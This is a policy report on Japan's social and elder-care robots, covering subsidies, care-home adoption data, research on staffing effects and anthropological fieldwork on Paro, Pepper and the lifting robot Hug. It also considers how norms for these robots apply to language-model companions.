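# Japan's social and elder-care robots and the governance of emotionally engaging AI

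## The robots, the care system and the question

Companies in Japan have sold robots as companions since 1999, when Sony released Aibo, a robotic dog. In the 2010s the government began to pay for robots in elder care. These two histories only partly overlap. A *social robot* is a robot whose main function is to interact with people. A *care robot*, as Japanese policy uses the term, is any device that counts as robotic help in elder care. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* (Nguyen and Saito, 2025) reproduces the health ministry's definition of a robot, which covers any machine that senses information, makes a judgement and moves.

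Much equipment with no social function fits that definition. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* sorts nursing-home robots into transfer aids, which help staff lift residents; mobility robots, which help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet; and monitoring and communication systems. Social robots belong to the last group, alongside sensors that alert staff when a resident has slipped out of bed. A figure for the adoption of care robots is therefore weak evidence about the adoption of companion robots.

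### Ageing, living alone and the shortage of care workers

In September 2026 the government estimated that 36.24 million people in Japan were 65 or older, a record 29.6% of the population, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s elderly population makes up record 29%, highest among other nations* (2026). Italy comes next among countries of at least 40 million people, with 25.6%. The number of older people in Japan rose by only 20,000 in a year, and their share is climbing mainly because the rest of the population is shrinking. Faster growth will return when people born in the 1971 to 1974 baby boom pass 65, and the national population institute projects 39.45 million older people in 2045, or 36.3% of the total. Some places have already passed that share. In the 2025 census it ranged from 22.8% in Tokyo to 40.0% in Akita, a prefecture in the rural north-east, as Japan Today's *Japan elderly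 population hits fresh high at 29.4%* reports.

More older people in Japan live alone than ever before. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare estimated from a June 2025 survey that 9.34 million people aged 65 or over lived alone, or 23.2% of the age group, up from 1.28 million, or 10.1%, in 1986. Three-generation households were the most common arrangement in 1986, making up 44.8% of households with an older member, but had fallen to 5.8% by 2025.

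The Japanese Cabinet Office's 2026 white paper on ageing gives a lower projection of 8.16 million older people living alone in 2025. Most of the gap seems to come from the survey's scaling, since its results imply a total of 40.2 million older people, about four million more than the official population estimate. The Cabinet Office's figure is 22.5% of that official estimate, so the two sources nearly agree on the proportion, but the absolute number deserves some caution. The white paper's projection for 2050 is 10.84 million, with 26.1% of older men and 29.3% of older women living alone.

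The market in Japan for products that offer conversation extends well beyond care homes, because people of all ages live alone or feel lonely. The Japan Times cites a national survey, released in 2022, in which nearly one person in three reported some loneliness. It also cites a projection that single-person households of all ages will rise from 38% of the total in 2020 to 44.3% in 2050, though people who live alone are not necessarily lonely.

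Japan's care workforce grew from 549,000 in 2000 to 1.53 million in 2012, according to Nguyen and Saito, but need has grown too. In July 2024 the health ministry forecast that Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, some 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022. That difference is the shortfall if the workforce stays at its 2022 size, not a forecast of unfilled posts. Among the reasons recruitment is hard, Nguyen and Saito mention night shifts, a reputation for low pay and lower back pain, which 70% of care workers report. The back pain helps explain why so much of the policy on care robots concerns lifting.

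### How long-term care insurance works

Long-term care insurance, Japan's compulsory public scheme for elder care, began in April 2000. Municipalities run it. Everyone aged 40 or over pays premiums, which cover half the cost of benefits. Taxes cover the other half, with about as much coming from the central government as from prefectures and municipalities together. A person who needs help applies to the municipality, which assesses the applicant and assigns one of seven levels of need, two of "support" and five of "care". The level determines which services the insurance will pay for and how much of them. The user pays 10% of the price, or 20% or 30% on a higher income, and the insurance pays the provider the rest.

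According to Nguyen and Saito, the national average premium for people aged 65 and over rose from 2,911 yen a month in 2000 to 5,869 yen in 2018, and is forecast to reach 9,200 yen by 2040. Many people in this age group live on pensions, so every addition to what the insurance covers has a visible cost to its beneficiaries.

The national government fixes the prices of insured care, which matters for robots because a care home that buys a robotic seal cannot add the cost to residents' bills for that care. The home has to pay from its own margin, save the money elsewhere or obtain a subsidy. A private buyer of a robot dog pays the whole price. This difference is one reason why the use of social robots has developed rather separately in homes and in institutions.

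### Four robots

**Paro** is a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology began work on it in 1993, and it went on general sale in Japan in 2005 for about 350,000 yen. It senses touch, light, sound, temperature and its own posture, and it responds by crying, blinking and moving its head and flippers. It tends to repeat whatever it did just before it was last petted.

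**Aibo**, Sony's robot dog, cost 250,000 yen at its launch in 1999. Sony dropped the line in 2006 and released a new model in 2018. The Associated Press reported in *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) that this model is also sold out and no longer made. Its cameras and sensors let it recognise its owner's face and its surroundings, and it barks, cocks its head, waddles towards people and reacts to petting.

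**Pepper** is a white humanoid on wheels, about 120 centimetres tall, with a tablet on its chest. The telecoms group SoftBank unveiled it in 2014 and began selling it to consumers in 2015 for 198,000 yen, plus monthly fees totalling several times that sum over a three-year contract. It uses cameras, microphones and touch sensors to find a face, follow speech and estimate the speaker's mood, and it answers with gestures and spoken lines.

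**LOVOT** is made by Groove X, a Tokyo start-up founded by Kaname Hayashi, who had earlier worked on Pepper. The company announced it in December 2018 at roughly 300,000 yen plus a monthly fee, and deliveries began the next year. The robot is warm and soft-bodied, moves on wheels, and uses a camera and touch sensors to tell people apart. It approaches people who have treated it kindly, lifts its arms as if asking for a cuddle, and makes sounds but does not speak.

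### A fixed repertoire and generated words

In all four robots, as launched, the control software works in broadly the same way. The program uses sensor readings to update internal values (battery level, time since the last touch, a number that stands for mood), then selects from movements and sounds that the makers prepared. Learning changes what it selects, so an Aibo that has been petted often behaves differently from a new one. The Associated Press writer described the effect as a "disarming illusion of a personality". But learning does not add a bark that Sony never made, and new material arrives only when the company sends a software update. In this report, a *fixed repertoire* is a finite stock of behaviours that the maker could in principle check in full before sale, even though the robot may still surprise its owner. Even Pepper, the talker among the four, mostly spoke lines that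 people had written.

A *language-model companion* is an app or device that uses a large language model to hold a continuing, emotionally engaging conversation with its user. The model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Besides the user's last remark, the text given to the model usually includes the maker's instructions, a description of the character and some record of earlier conversations.

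Cotomo is a Japanese voice app for small talk. According to The Japan Times, its maker, the start-up Starley, combines speech recognition, its own language model, emotion detection and speech synthesis. Users can describe the companion they want in up to 4,000 characters, but a phrase as short as "flirtatiously dominant guy" is enough for the system to draft a personality, which they can then adjust. The app recalls topics from previous conversations and fills the pause before an answer with murmurs of agreement, which makes the delay hard to notice. Starley made the character seem less clever after users complained that a very intelligent partner was hard to talk to.

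Cotomo has no fixed list of replies for Starley to review. The company can write instructions, train the model differently and filter the output (it already blocks prohibited language and some sensitive topics), but these measures only make certain replies less likely or block them before they reach the user. Starley therefore has much weaker control over what Cotomo says than a company that chooses every bark its robot makes.

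Robots like Paro also differ from language models in what their output can mean. Paro's cry asserts nothing, so it can't be false, though a person may take it for affection and the design arguably invites them to. A language model can produce false statements, promises, medical advice and declarations of love as readily as remarks about the weather. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since makers have begun to put language models into robot bodies, but it is clear enough to be useful.

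### Attachment, dependence, disclosure and vulnerable users

*Attachment* is a lasting emotional bond in which the user seeks out the robot or AI and is distressed by its loss. Yoshiyuki Katsuno, a Sony official, told the Associated Press that owners who give up an Aibo feel they are parting with something that has become "like their own child". Sony has an interest in that description, but it is a fair illustration of attachment.

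*Dependence* is use that the person can no longer regulate and that harms the rest of their life. Attachment or heavy use alone is not dependence. Some people talk to Cotomo for as much as five hours a day, which is a reason to ask about their sleep, work and friendships, but all three could still be fine.

The distinction matters because rules against dependence have to target something measurable, which may be the wrong thing to target. Hachioji, a city in western Tokyo, ran a three-month trial of a listening chatbot in 2025 and limited each conversation to 15 turns, expressly to keep residents from becoming dependent on it. Even with that limit, sessions lasted about 63 minutes on average, according to The Japan Times.

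*Disclosure* means making clear to users that their partner is a machine, and what it can and cannot feel, remember or do. Making clear that it is a machine is trivial for a robot seal but harder for a voice on the telephone. Explaining its abilities and limits is difficult for both. An owner who knows that Aibo is a machine may still be unsure whether it remembers them from last week, which it may well do, or whether it misses them while they are out.

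A *vulnerable user* is a person whose age, dementia, illness or isolation makes it harder to judge the machine or to stop using it. These are separate difficulties, and a safeguard against one can be useless against the other. Someone with dementia may not understand what the robot seal is, but a care worker can easily take it away at the end of the session. A lonely person of forty may understand exactly what a chatbot is and still be unable to stop using it.

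### Law, guidance and settled practice

Three kinds of norm govern how people in Japan make, sell and use these machines. *Law* is binding and enforceable. A care home that ignores the rules of long-term care insurance, for example, can lose its place in the scheme. *Official guidance*, which lawyers call soft law, comes from government or bodies it funds. It is not binding, and ignoring it carries no penalty. In March 2021, for instance, the Mitsubishi Research Institute published advice on the safe use of care robots with health ministry funding. Nguyen and Saito note that the advice drew on near misses in a survey of 600 facilities.

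*Settled practice* is what people regularly do and expect of one another without any official text calling for it. Much of what follows is settled practice. A central example is *staff-mediated use*, in which a care worker chooses when the robot appears, watches the interaction and ends it. Owners and manufacturers also have their own practices. Sony, for example, repairs Aibos that owners have donated and places them in hospitals and other facilities, though it could stop at any time.

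Practice of this sort is harder to study than law, because the evidence is in fieldwork, interviews and news reports, and one can easily mistake the habits of a single well-run home for a national norm. A more important weakness here is that a practice can depend entirely on its circumstances, whereas a statute still applies when they change, even if it applies badly. If a robot seal does no harm to residents with dementia because a care worker is sitting next to them, the protection comes from the care worker, and someone alone at home at night, talking to an AI on a phone, doesn't have it.

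Japan has had more than 25 years to learn to live with robots that people grow fond of. Nearly all of that experience is with machines whose makers chose every sound and movement in advance. Do the norms that formed around those machines suit AI companions that generate their own words?

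## How public money put robots into care homes, and what the adoption data show

Japan's ministries have helped pay for robots in care homes because the homes can't pass the cost on to residents. The funding is mainly meant to reduce strain on care workers' backs and save them time. Companion robots can qualify for the same funding, but few homes have bought one.

### A list of tasks for robots

In 2012 the health ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry listed the care tasks they wanted robots to help with. The list largely determines which machines get public money. The economy ministry uses it when funding companies that develop devices, and the health ministry uses it when funding trials in care homes and, later, purchases.

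A national Robot Strategy followed in 2015. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its goals for elder care. One was to lower care workers' risk of back pain by using machines to help with lifting. The other was to raise from 60% to 80% the share of people who want to use robots when they provide care. This second goal is slightly odd, since people can want to use a machine that doesn't help them.

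The ministries revised their list in 2014, 2017 and June 2024. The last revision renamed the "priority areas for robot technology" the "priority areas for long-term care technology" from fiscal 2025. In a joint press release, *Revision of the Priority Areas for Robot Technology in Long-Term Care*, the ministries gave the growing use of networked devices and data as a reason. The new name is more accurate, since the list now includes software for keeping care records.

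The current list has nine areas, divided into sixteen kinds of device. The three new areas are rehabilitation exercises, meals and nutrition, and support for people with dementia. Communication devices share an area with monitoring systems and are defined only as equipment that supports communication by older people. A talking humanoid fits that definition, but so might much equipment that nobody would call a companion. A robot like Paro could plausibly count as either a communication device or dementia support. Figures for "communication devices" therefore only approximate the use of social robots in care, though they are the nearest thing Japan has to national statistics on it.

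### What one robot costs a home

Subsidies for buyers began in 2015, when the central government gave each prefecture a fund for improving care services and allowed it to spend part of the money on robots. By 2017 a typical prefecture paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen, and funded applicants in the order they applied until it reached its planned number of robots. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered such subsidies, according to Eggleston and colleagues.

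The terms have become much more generous. The health ministry's *Trends in Policy on Long-Term Care Technology* (2026) sets out the rules for the current fund. The central government contributes two-thirds of the fund. A prefecture pays at least half the price of a device, or at least three-quarters if the home meets extra conditions. The subsidy is capped at 1 million yen for each lifting or bathing device and 300,000 yen for any other device.

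Suppose a care home buys one communication robot. Care providers reported an average price of about 393,700 yen for such devices in autumn 2025, according to the health ministry's *Survey on Better Workplaces through Productivity in Long-Term Care* (2026). The prefecture would pay three-quarters of that price, or 295,275 yen, which is just under the cap of 300,000 yen. The home would pay the remaining 98,425 yen. Under the typical terms of 2017, the prefecture would have paid only 100,000 yen and the home 293,700 yen.

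The cap takes effect when a device costs more than 400,000 yen, and the home pays all of the cost above that amount. Chiba Prefecture, east of Tokyo, gives applicants the example of a nursing home that buys 20 mobility aids at 600,000 yen each. Three-quarters of the price would be 450,000 yen, but the prefecture pays only 300,000 yen per aid. The home therefore receives 6 million yen towards a 12 million yen bill, which is half the cost instead of the advertised three-quarters.

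Prices also vary widely around the average. Of the 117 providers that told the ministry what they had paid for a communication device, 24 paid less than 50,000 yen and 41 paid 500,000 yen or more. These prices exclude monthly fees and repairs. Among providers that had adopted no technology at all, 67.9% cited the purchase price as a reason and 48.8% cited running costs. Cost is only part of the explanation, since two-thirds of these non-adopters had never applied for a subsidy, and about half of those who hadn't applied said there was no device they wanted.

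In return for the money, the ministry requires every applicant to submit a plan for improving productivity, accept outside advice or training, and report on the effects. To get the three-quarters rate, a home must also make its staffing more efficient, maintain or improve the quality of care, and promise to pass any financial gain on to staff as wages. Residential homes must also set up a committee on safety, quality and staff workload. These conditions are sensible for a hoist but rather awkward for a robot seal, because the home has to fit the seal into a plan for saving labour when the point of having it may be that a resident enjoys it.

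### Fees that reward sensors

A subsidy helps with a purchase once, while the fees that long-term care insurance pays are a steadier source of money. The health ministry has used these fees three times to encourage the use of technology.

The health ministry introduced fee incentives for technology in care homes in 2018 and expanded them in 2021, both times before much of the evidence was available. Its *Survey to Test the Effects of Care Robots* records that in 2018 it adjusted the bonus for employing more than the minimum number of night staff in homes where monitoring devices made care more effective. During the same round of fee-setting, the officials and advisers involved noted that the effects of care robots still needed to be tested. The 2021 revision loosened the conditions for the night bonus and two other supplements, and relaxed some staffing standards, for homes that used technology.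 The ministry then surveyed providers to find out what these changes had done, as it explains in *Survey on the Use of Technology in Care Settings* (2023).

In 2024 the ministry created a separate productivity supplement with two levels. The lower level pays 10 points per resident a month and requires at least one of three technologies: monitoring devices, headsets or similar equipment that lets staff talk to one another, and software for care records. The higher level pays 100 points and requires all three, plus proof of results and a sensible division of work among staff. Communication robots don't count towards either level. A point is worth about 10 yen, so a home with 50 residents earns about 5,000 yen a month at the lower level and 50,000 at the higher one.

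Insurance claims for August 2025 show that 22.1% of eligible services received the lower supplement and 2.7% received the higher one. Among services on the lower level, the most common reason for not moving up, cited by 61.6%, was the difficulty of providing monitoring devices for every resident. The incentive therefore encourages homes to buy more sensors, and spending its own share of the money on a social robot does not help a home qualify for the higher payment.

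The 2024 revision also let some residential homes work with fewer staff. The usual minimum is one care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care. A home that uses several technologies can reduce this to 0.9 for every three, which means 27 staff instead of 30 for 90 residents. It must first try the arrangement for at least three months while keeping to the normal ratio, and show with data that staff workload has fallen without a loss of quality. Hardly any homes have used this option. The ministry's analysis of reports for fiscal 2024 includes only eight.

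### What a device had to prove

Physical safety has the clearest standard, ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, machines that physically assist a person's movement, and machines that carry people. The manufacturer identifies hazards such as collisions, trapped fingers, falls and battery fires, reduces them through design, and then tests whether the measures work. Compliance is voluntary. A certificate is good evidence that a lifting robot is unlikely to drop someone, but not that the robot is worth having. A robot seal doesn't fit easily into any of the three groups, and its most interesting risks are not mechanical.

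Products aimed at subsidised buyers go through a different check. Since January 2025 the Association for Technical Aids, a foundation that keeps a national database of assistive products, has published a catalogue of devices for which homes can seek support. Manufacturers apply, and a committee of outside experts decides whether each product belongs in one of the priority areas. The committee can review a product again if doubts arise about its safety or effectiveness. With the catalogue, prefectures don't have to judge each device themselves, although they can still decide on products that it leaves out.

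The strongest evidence that these tools are useful is the time they save. In 38 facilities, monitoring sensors cut the time each night worker spent on direct care, rounds and walking between rooms by an average of 17 minutes. In another nine facilities, software and similar tools saved about six minutes a shift on records and communication. The health ministry cites such savings as its reason for focusing equipment support in a 22-billion-yen programme on sensors, headsets and record software. Public money covers four-fifths of the cost of equipment under the programme, which also helps providers cooperate and improve their management.

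Saving staff time does not always benefit residents. The 17 minutes include time spent caring for people directly as well as time in the corridor. Among providers with monitoring devices, 40.4% had replaced regular night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 35.8% had made rounds less frequent. Many residents will be glad not to have someone open the door at three in the morning, but those who lie awake and look forward to the visit are worse off, and a time study would still count the change as an improvement.

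Prefectures also collect reports from the homes they subsidise. Shiga Prefecture's *Summary of Reported Effects of Introducing Care Robots* covers 116 providers that received money between fiscal 2021 and 2023. About 83% felt their work had become more efficient, and about 98% wanted to introduce more robots. These figures are weak evidence because the respondents had chosen the devices and were reporting to the office that had paid for them.

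There has been some research on emotional effects. In fiscal 2016 the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, a state funding body, paid for a large trial of communication robots with roughly a thousand older people in about a hundred care facilities. The trial mainly tested whether residents became more active and independent in daily life, and the widely repeated result is that about a third of them did. That figure includes some residents who would have improved anyway, because it doesn't compare users with similar people who had no robot. Activity is also only a partial guide to feeling, since a resident might get out of bed more often because a robot reminds her to, without caring about the robot.

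The stated aim of later work in Kanagawa, the prefecture south of Tokyo, was productivity. In its *Analysis for the Fiscal 2024 Care Robot Project* (2025), Kanagawa University of Human Services assessed most devices by comparing results from before and after homes began using them, but its statistical analysis of communication robots compared users with non-users. That comparison is hard to interpret because staff tend to offer robots to residents who seem likely to enjoy them, so the two groups may have differed in mood and sociability from the start.

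Homes that receive the 2024 fee supplement must report each year on changes in residents' quality of life, using the WHO-5 or a similar scale. The WHO-5 is a short World Health Organization questionnaire in which people rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt, for example, cheerful or calm. The state deserves some credit for now asking how residents feel, but it asks in connection with sensors, headsets and software. A rise in the average score could reflect better sleep or less hurried staff, and the scale has no question about whether residents are fond of a machine or upset when it is taken away.

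The evidence was still patchy in early 2025, so the medical research agency commissioned *Survey for Building an Evidence Base for Robotic Care Devices* (2025). The Japan Research Institute, a consultancy, reviewed which effects researchers had tested for each category of device, interviewed care providers and identified effects that still needed testing. Researchers have also run clinical trials of Paro, but a home's eligibility for a robot subsidy did not depend on good results in those trials.

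A ministry that pays three-quarters of a robot's price is in a strong position to set conditions. It could have required homes to watch for distress when staff take a robot away, or to record how they explain the robot to people with dementia. The published conditions cover productivity, safety, staffing and the general quality of care. They leave attachment and disclosure to the homes, so any norms for social robots on those subjects had to come mostly from staff and manufacturers.

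### Which robots homes bought

Three surveys show adoption by type. Eggleston and colleagues use 2017 responses from 857 nursing homes. The Care Work Foundation's *Summary of the Fiscal 2023 Fact-Finding Survey on Long-Term Care Work* (2024) reports what 1,192 residential facilities used every day. The health ministry's autumn 2025 survey covers 2,565 providers of residential and overnight care.

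| Type of device | 2017: home has at least one | Fiscal 2023: home uses it daily | 2025: provider has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | 67.4% (bed sensors) | 47.2% |
| Lifting and transfer | 7.7% | 6.8% | 15.8% |
| Bathing | 2.9% | 7.6% | 26.2% |
| Toileting | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Communication | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The columns don't form a proper time series. The Care Work Foundation counted devices in daily use, while the other two surveys counted devices even if homes rarely switched them on. The foundation's bed sensors include simple pressure mats, whereas the health ministry's monitoring category refers to systems with sensors and a connection to other equipment. The 2025 sample is also broader, with small group homes as well as large nursing homes. This probably explains why the monitoring figure seems to fall between 2023 and 2025, even though the ministry's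 own series shows it rising from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2%.

Even with those cautions, robots are common in Japanese care homes only if the term includes monitoring devices such as under-mattress sensors. The share of homes with monitoring devices rose from about one in seven to nearly half, while the share with communication devices was 2.8% in 2017 and 2.9% in 2025, despite eight years of steadily improving subsidies. Daily use is even rarer. The Care Work Foundation's figure was 1.1%, or about 13 of its 1,192 facilities, and 0.3% across all types of care, including home visits and day centres. Dementia-support devices, a category that may include a few more social robots, were at only 1.3% in 2025.

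In a health ministry survey, 36 of 191 providers that had bought communication devices, or 18.8%, had stopped using them. The rate was almost the same for lifting devices, such as hoists and powered suits, at 18.7%, but only 2.7% for bathing devices and 1.8% for monitoring devices. The sample is small, and the survey summary gives no reasons. Providers may be more likely to keep using devices that are less trouble to use. A sensor works while staff do something else, but someone has to fetch a lifting suit or sit down with a robot. Fieldwork in care homes has found robots adding to the work of the staff they were supposed to help.

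Homes buy communication devices for different reasons from most other equipment. Of the 191 providers, 82.7% wanted better care, a heading under which the ministry puts residents' independence, social participation and chances to communicate. Only 54.5% mentioned the burden on staff, compared with 94.1% of those who bought lifting devices. When the ministry asked which of their aims had been met, 67.0% of communication-device buyers felt that care had improved and 45.0% felt that the burden on staff had eased. Another 11.5% saw no effect on any aim, the highest share for any type of device. (The ministry's summary puts this share below a tenth for every device, but its own table disagrees.)

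Most buyers were fairly satisfied, but these are managers' impressions, and "better care" could mean that a resident began to speak again after months of silence or just had a pleasant fifteen minutes. The ministry asked owners of sensors and of lifting, bathing and exercise equipment more detailed questions, including how often staff used a device and why it was bought. It published no such answers for communication devices.

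### Subsidies as a natural experiment

The best-known finding about robots in Japanese care homes, from Eggleston and colleagues, is that homes with robots employed 28% more care workers. This is surprising if you expect robots to replace people.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. In 2017, the 26% of homes that had any robot were larger than the rest, more often had a personnel manager, and were more likely to be raising wages to keep staff. If such homes also employ more people, the robots may not be the reason. The researchers therefore looked for a factor that made some homes more likely to buy robots but was otherwise unrelated to their staffing.

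The researchers used differences in subsidies between prefectures to estimate how robots affected staffing, a method economists call instrumental variables. For each prefecture, they divided the number of robots it planned to subsidise in 2017 by the number of nursing homes there. This ratio ranged from zero to 1.16 and averaged 0.21. A home was about four percentage points more likely to own a robot where the ratio was 0.1 higher, after allowing for the home's size, residents, equipment and management and for local conditions. Stanford University describes this as a "geographic nudge". The researchers then checked whether homes that had received a stronger nudge also had more staff.

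The method works only if the planned subsidies affected staffing through robots alone. This is plausible because prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets and ageing populations, robot money was a small part of a much larger budget, and the researchers accounted for other local schemes to recruit workers. But prefectures that are quick to subsidise robots may also be more active in helping their care homes in ways that no data set records.

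With this method, robot adoption was associated with 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall. The entire increase was among non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The estimates for regular employees were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to report that keeping staff was a problem, a large difference given that roughly a third of all homes reported it.

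The average home in the sample had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about twelve more people, which is a lot to attribute to machines that mostly cost a few hundred thousand yen each. The conventional 95% range is wide, from about 13% to 42%. The percentages are approximations, because the researchers estimated effects on the logarithm of staff numbers and read the coefficients directly as percentages. The exact figure for care workers is 32%, a small difference. The difference is much larger for non-regular care workers, whose number the researchers describe as approximately doubling, although their coefficient of 1.062 implies that it nearly tripled. An effect of that size looks too large to take literally, even if its direction is right.

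Part of the increase may reflect the survey's method, which counts people rather than hours. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two part-timers, its headcount goes up while the amount of care stays the same. Eggleston and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. Their finding that adopting robots did not significantly increase revenue supports this. With fees fixed and most homes nearly full, it is hard to see how a home could have paid for a quarter more labour. The safest reading is that robots did not push workers out, seem to have helped homes keep them, and may have made it easier to organise the work in shorter shifts.

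The result has little to do with social robots. The estimate pools all kinds of robots, and only 2.8% of the 857 homes, about 24, had a communication robot. Sensors and lifting devices almost certainly drive the result. The mechanisms that the researchers find most plausible, less physical strain and less anxiety at night, also fit those devices. In their January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, about 86% agreed that wearable lifting robots reduce pain and other physical strain, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve mental stress. For communication robots, they cite a separate study by Obayashi and Masuyama, which found that the robots eased the burden on staff during night shifts.

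Lee and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the Eggleston team, surveyed nursing homes again between 2020 and 2022, this time focusing on residents. In homes that used robots, residents had fewer pressure ulcers and staff restrained them less often. Robots were also doing a growing share of certain care tasks. Eggleston and colleagues, who summarise this work, describe the findings as correlations. The homes that responded were not a nationally representative sample. A well-managed home may also both buy robots and regularly turn residents in bed, which helps prevent pressure ulcers, and statistical controls may not fully account for such differences in management.

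Pressure ulcers and restraint are good measures of physical care, and restraint is also a good measure of dignity, but neither measures companionship. A home could do very well on both while its residents felt lonely, and a resident could love a robot seal without any change in either. None of the outcomes that Eggleston and colleagues report from the two projects concerns whether residents looked forward to a robot's company, believed that it cared about them, or missed it after staff had put it away.

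## What fieldworkers saw when robots entered a care home

James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months in a Japanese care home watching what residents and staff did with three robots. Surveys of purchases and staffing can't show this behaviour. In *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright (2023) concluded that the robots cost more than they saved, gave staff extra work and left less room for human contact. His conclusion and the survey finding that homes with robots employed more people and found it easier to keep them can both be true, mainly because the two projects studied different machines and measured different things.

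### The home and the engineers

Wright studied a publicly funded nursing home in Kanagawa, which he calls by the pseudonym Sakura. At the time it had 80 residents with an average age of 89. Almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. In a 2019 article, Wright counted 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time. He observed the home before, during and after its trials of a lifting robot called Hug, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. The trials lasted six weeks, according to Allison's (2024) review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

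Wright also spent three months with engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, who were running the government's main care-robot project. The engineers divided care into standard activities of daily living and looked for devices to help with each. Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that they had very little contact with care workers. Not all of the engineers were convinced by the project. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, quotes one who didn't know "whether robots are a practical solution".

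Wright calls the view behind the project "algorithmic care". On this view, care is a series of separate physical and verbal tasks that a person or machine carries out one after another. If that is right, a robot that can do one of the tasks should save staff the time they used to spend on it. Sakura was a reasonable place to test this, since its manager was keen enough on robots to arrange the trials.

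### Hug

Hug, designed to help with lifting, had the most obvious purpose of the three. Staff at Sakura moved residents by hand between bed, wheelchair, toilet and bath, and over 80% of them reported back pain. According to Marshall, a resident who needs lifting needs it about eight times a day. Allison's figure of 400 lifts a day only makes sense as a total for the whole home, equivalent to eight lifts each for 50 of the 80 residents. A machine that took over even half of these lifts would have greatly reduced the strain on staff's backs.

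Before Hug could move a resident, however, a care worker had to fetch it, wheel it to the room and find space for it beside the bed, then do the same for the next resident. The roboticist Andrew Hundt recounts in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) that Hug was too large for some rooms and corridors and caused traffic jams. It also suited some bodies better than others. Wright wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that only a few residents could use it comfortably and that staff stopped using it within days.

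Care workers objected to more than the inconvenience. They told Wright that they wanted to care with their own hands, and one objected to moving a resident "like a piece of luggage". Lifting was also when staff and residents joked, gossiped and reassured each other, and it was one of the few times in a busy day when a resident at Sakura had a care worker's full attention.

Other care workers have been happier to accept help with lifting. The Los Angeles Times' *Desperate for workers, aging Japan turns to robots for healthcare* (2019) describes a care worker at a nursing home near Tokyo who wears a robotic device on her hips. Such a device supports the worker's back and leaves her hands on the resident, so it avoids the objection Sakura's staff felt most strongly. In a 2018 survey by Helpman Japan, a recruitment service, satisfaction was particularly high among care workers whose employers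 had introduced lifting aids, whether or not the worker wore them. Sakura's verdict on Hug therefore reflects that machine, and how these particular staff understood lifting, more than it reflects lifting robots in general.

### Paro and Ito

Residents liked Paro best, and some actively welcomed it. Most of the objections came from staff, who worried that a machine would interfere with the personal touch they were supposed to provide.

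The resident who grew closest to Paro was an animal lover with dementia whom Wright calls Ito. She spent a lot of time with Paro, wanted to eat with it and took it back to her room to be alone with it. She also began to speak to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was "really good for Ito" and a source of stimulation. Others found the sight of the two together distasteful, and feared that Paro was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her room and into a world of her own.

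Wright's magazine article gives a stronger version, in which one resident, presumably Ito, refused to eat or go to bed without Paro beside her. Another resident kept trying to pull off the robot's fur. In response, the staff closely watched anyone who had it.

A resident who likes to have a toy seal at the table is attached to it, and a care home can easily live with that. Refusing to eat without the seal comes close to dependence, because the resident will have trouble eating as soon as the battery fails or the trial ends. The fear that Paro was worsening Ito's dementia is harder to assess. Dementia usually gets worse anyway, and a few weeks with one resident can't show how much of the change, if any, was due to the robot.

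Hundt objects that Wright's book reports what Ito did and what the staff thought of it, but hardly considers what she might have been getting from Paro. She may have felt calm or befriended, or the seal may have given her an excuse to escape a noisy room. Hundt draws partly on research about autistic people, some of whom reach old age in care homes without a diagnosis and find constant company exhausting. If staff take Paro away from such a person, she loses something that helps her, and pushing her to socialise does further harm.

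The suggestion about autism is a guess, and Hundt accepts that it may not fit any resident in the book, but his objection doesn't depend on it. Ito's behaviour could mean that she was losing touch with other people or that she had finally found some peace, and staff would need to know which before deciding how long she should have the robot. Asking a person with dementia is difficult but often possible. Staff could also check whether she was more or less willing to talk after an hour alone with Paro.

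Wright cites similarly strong reactions to Paro outside Sakura, among people with advanced dementia in several countries. In one case, care workers had to reorganise their routines because residents with the robot needed closer observation.

### Pepper

SoftBank marketed Pepper on its supposed emotional abilities. Before Pepper's launch, Popular Science's *Will Your Next Best Friend Be A Robot?* described it as Japan's first affordable social robot and stated that it could read emotions, though its software only estimated a person's mood. When consumer sales opened in June 2015, the first 1,000 robots sold out in about a minute.

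SoftBank's user agreement prohibited owners from using Pepper for sexual or indecent purposes. This is an early example of a manufacturer setting a written contractual rule, rather than just guidance, for how people may treat a social robot. But SoftBank had little chance of finding out what happened in a private home, and the rule seems better suited to protecting the company's reputation than to protecting owners. It does nothing for an owner who becomes too attached to the robot without using it indecently.

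By early 2018, about 500 care homes in Japan were using Pepper for games, exercise and simple conversation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). A SoftBank manager acknowledged that some care workers found Pepper difficult to set up. They wanted it to respond to spoken commands and move around without help, and the company hoped to add both functions that year.

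Sakura's manager had high hopes for Pepper. He dismissed Kabochan, a companion robot that looks like a soft toy of a small boy, as good for publicity but "not a real robot". He wanted Pepper to sing the national anthem or local songs to impress residents and staff, but the trial model had a fixed repertoire, so the people who knew which songs the residents loved couldn't add them.

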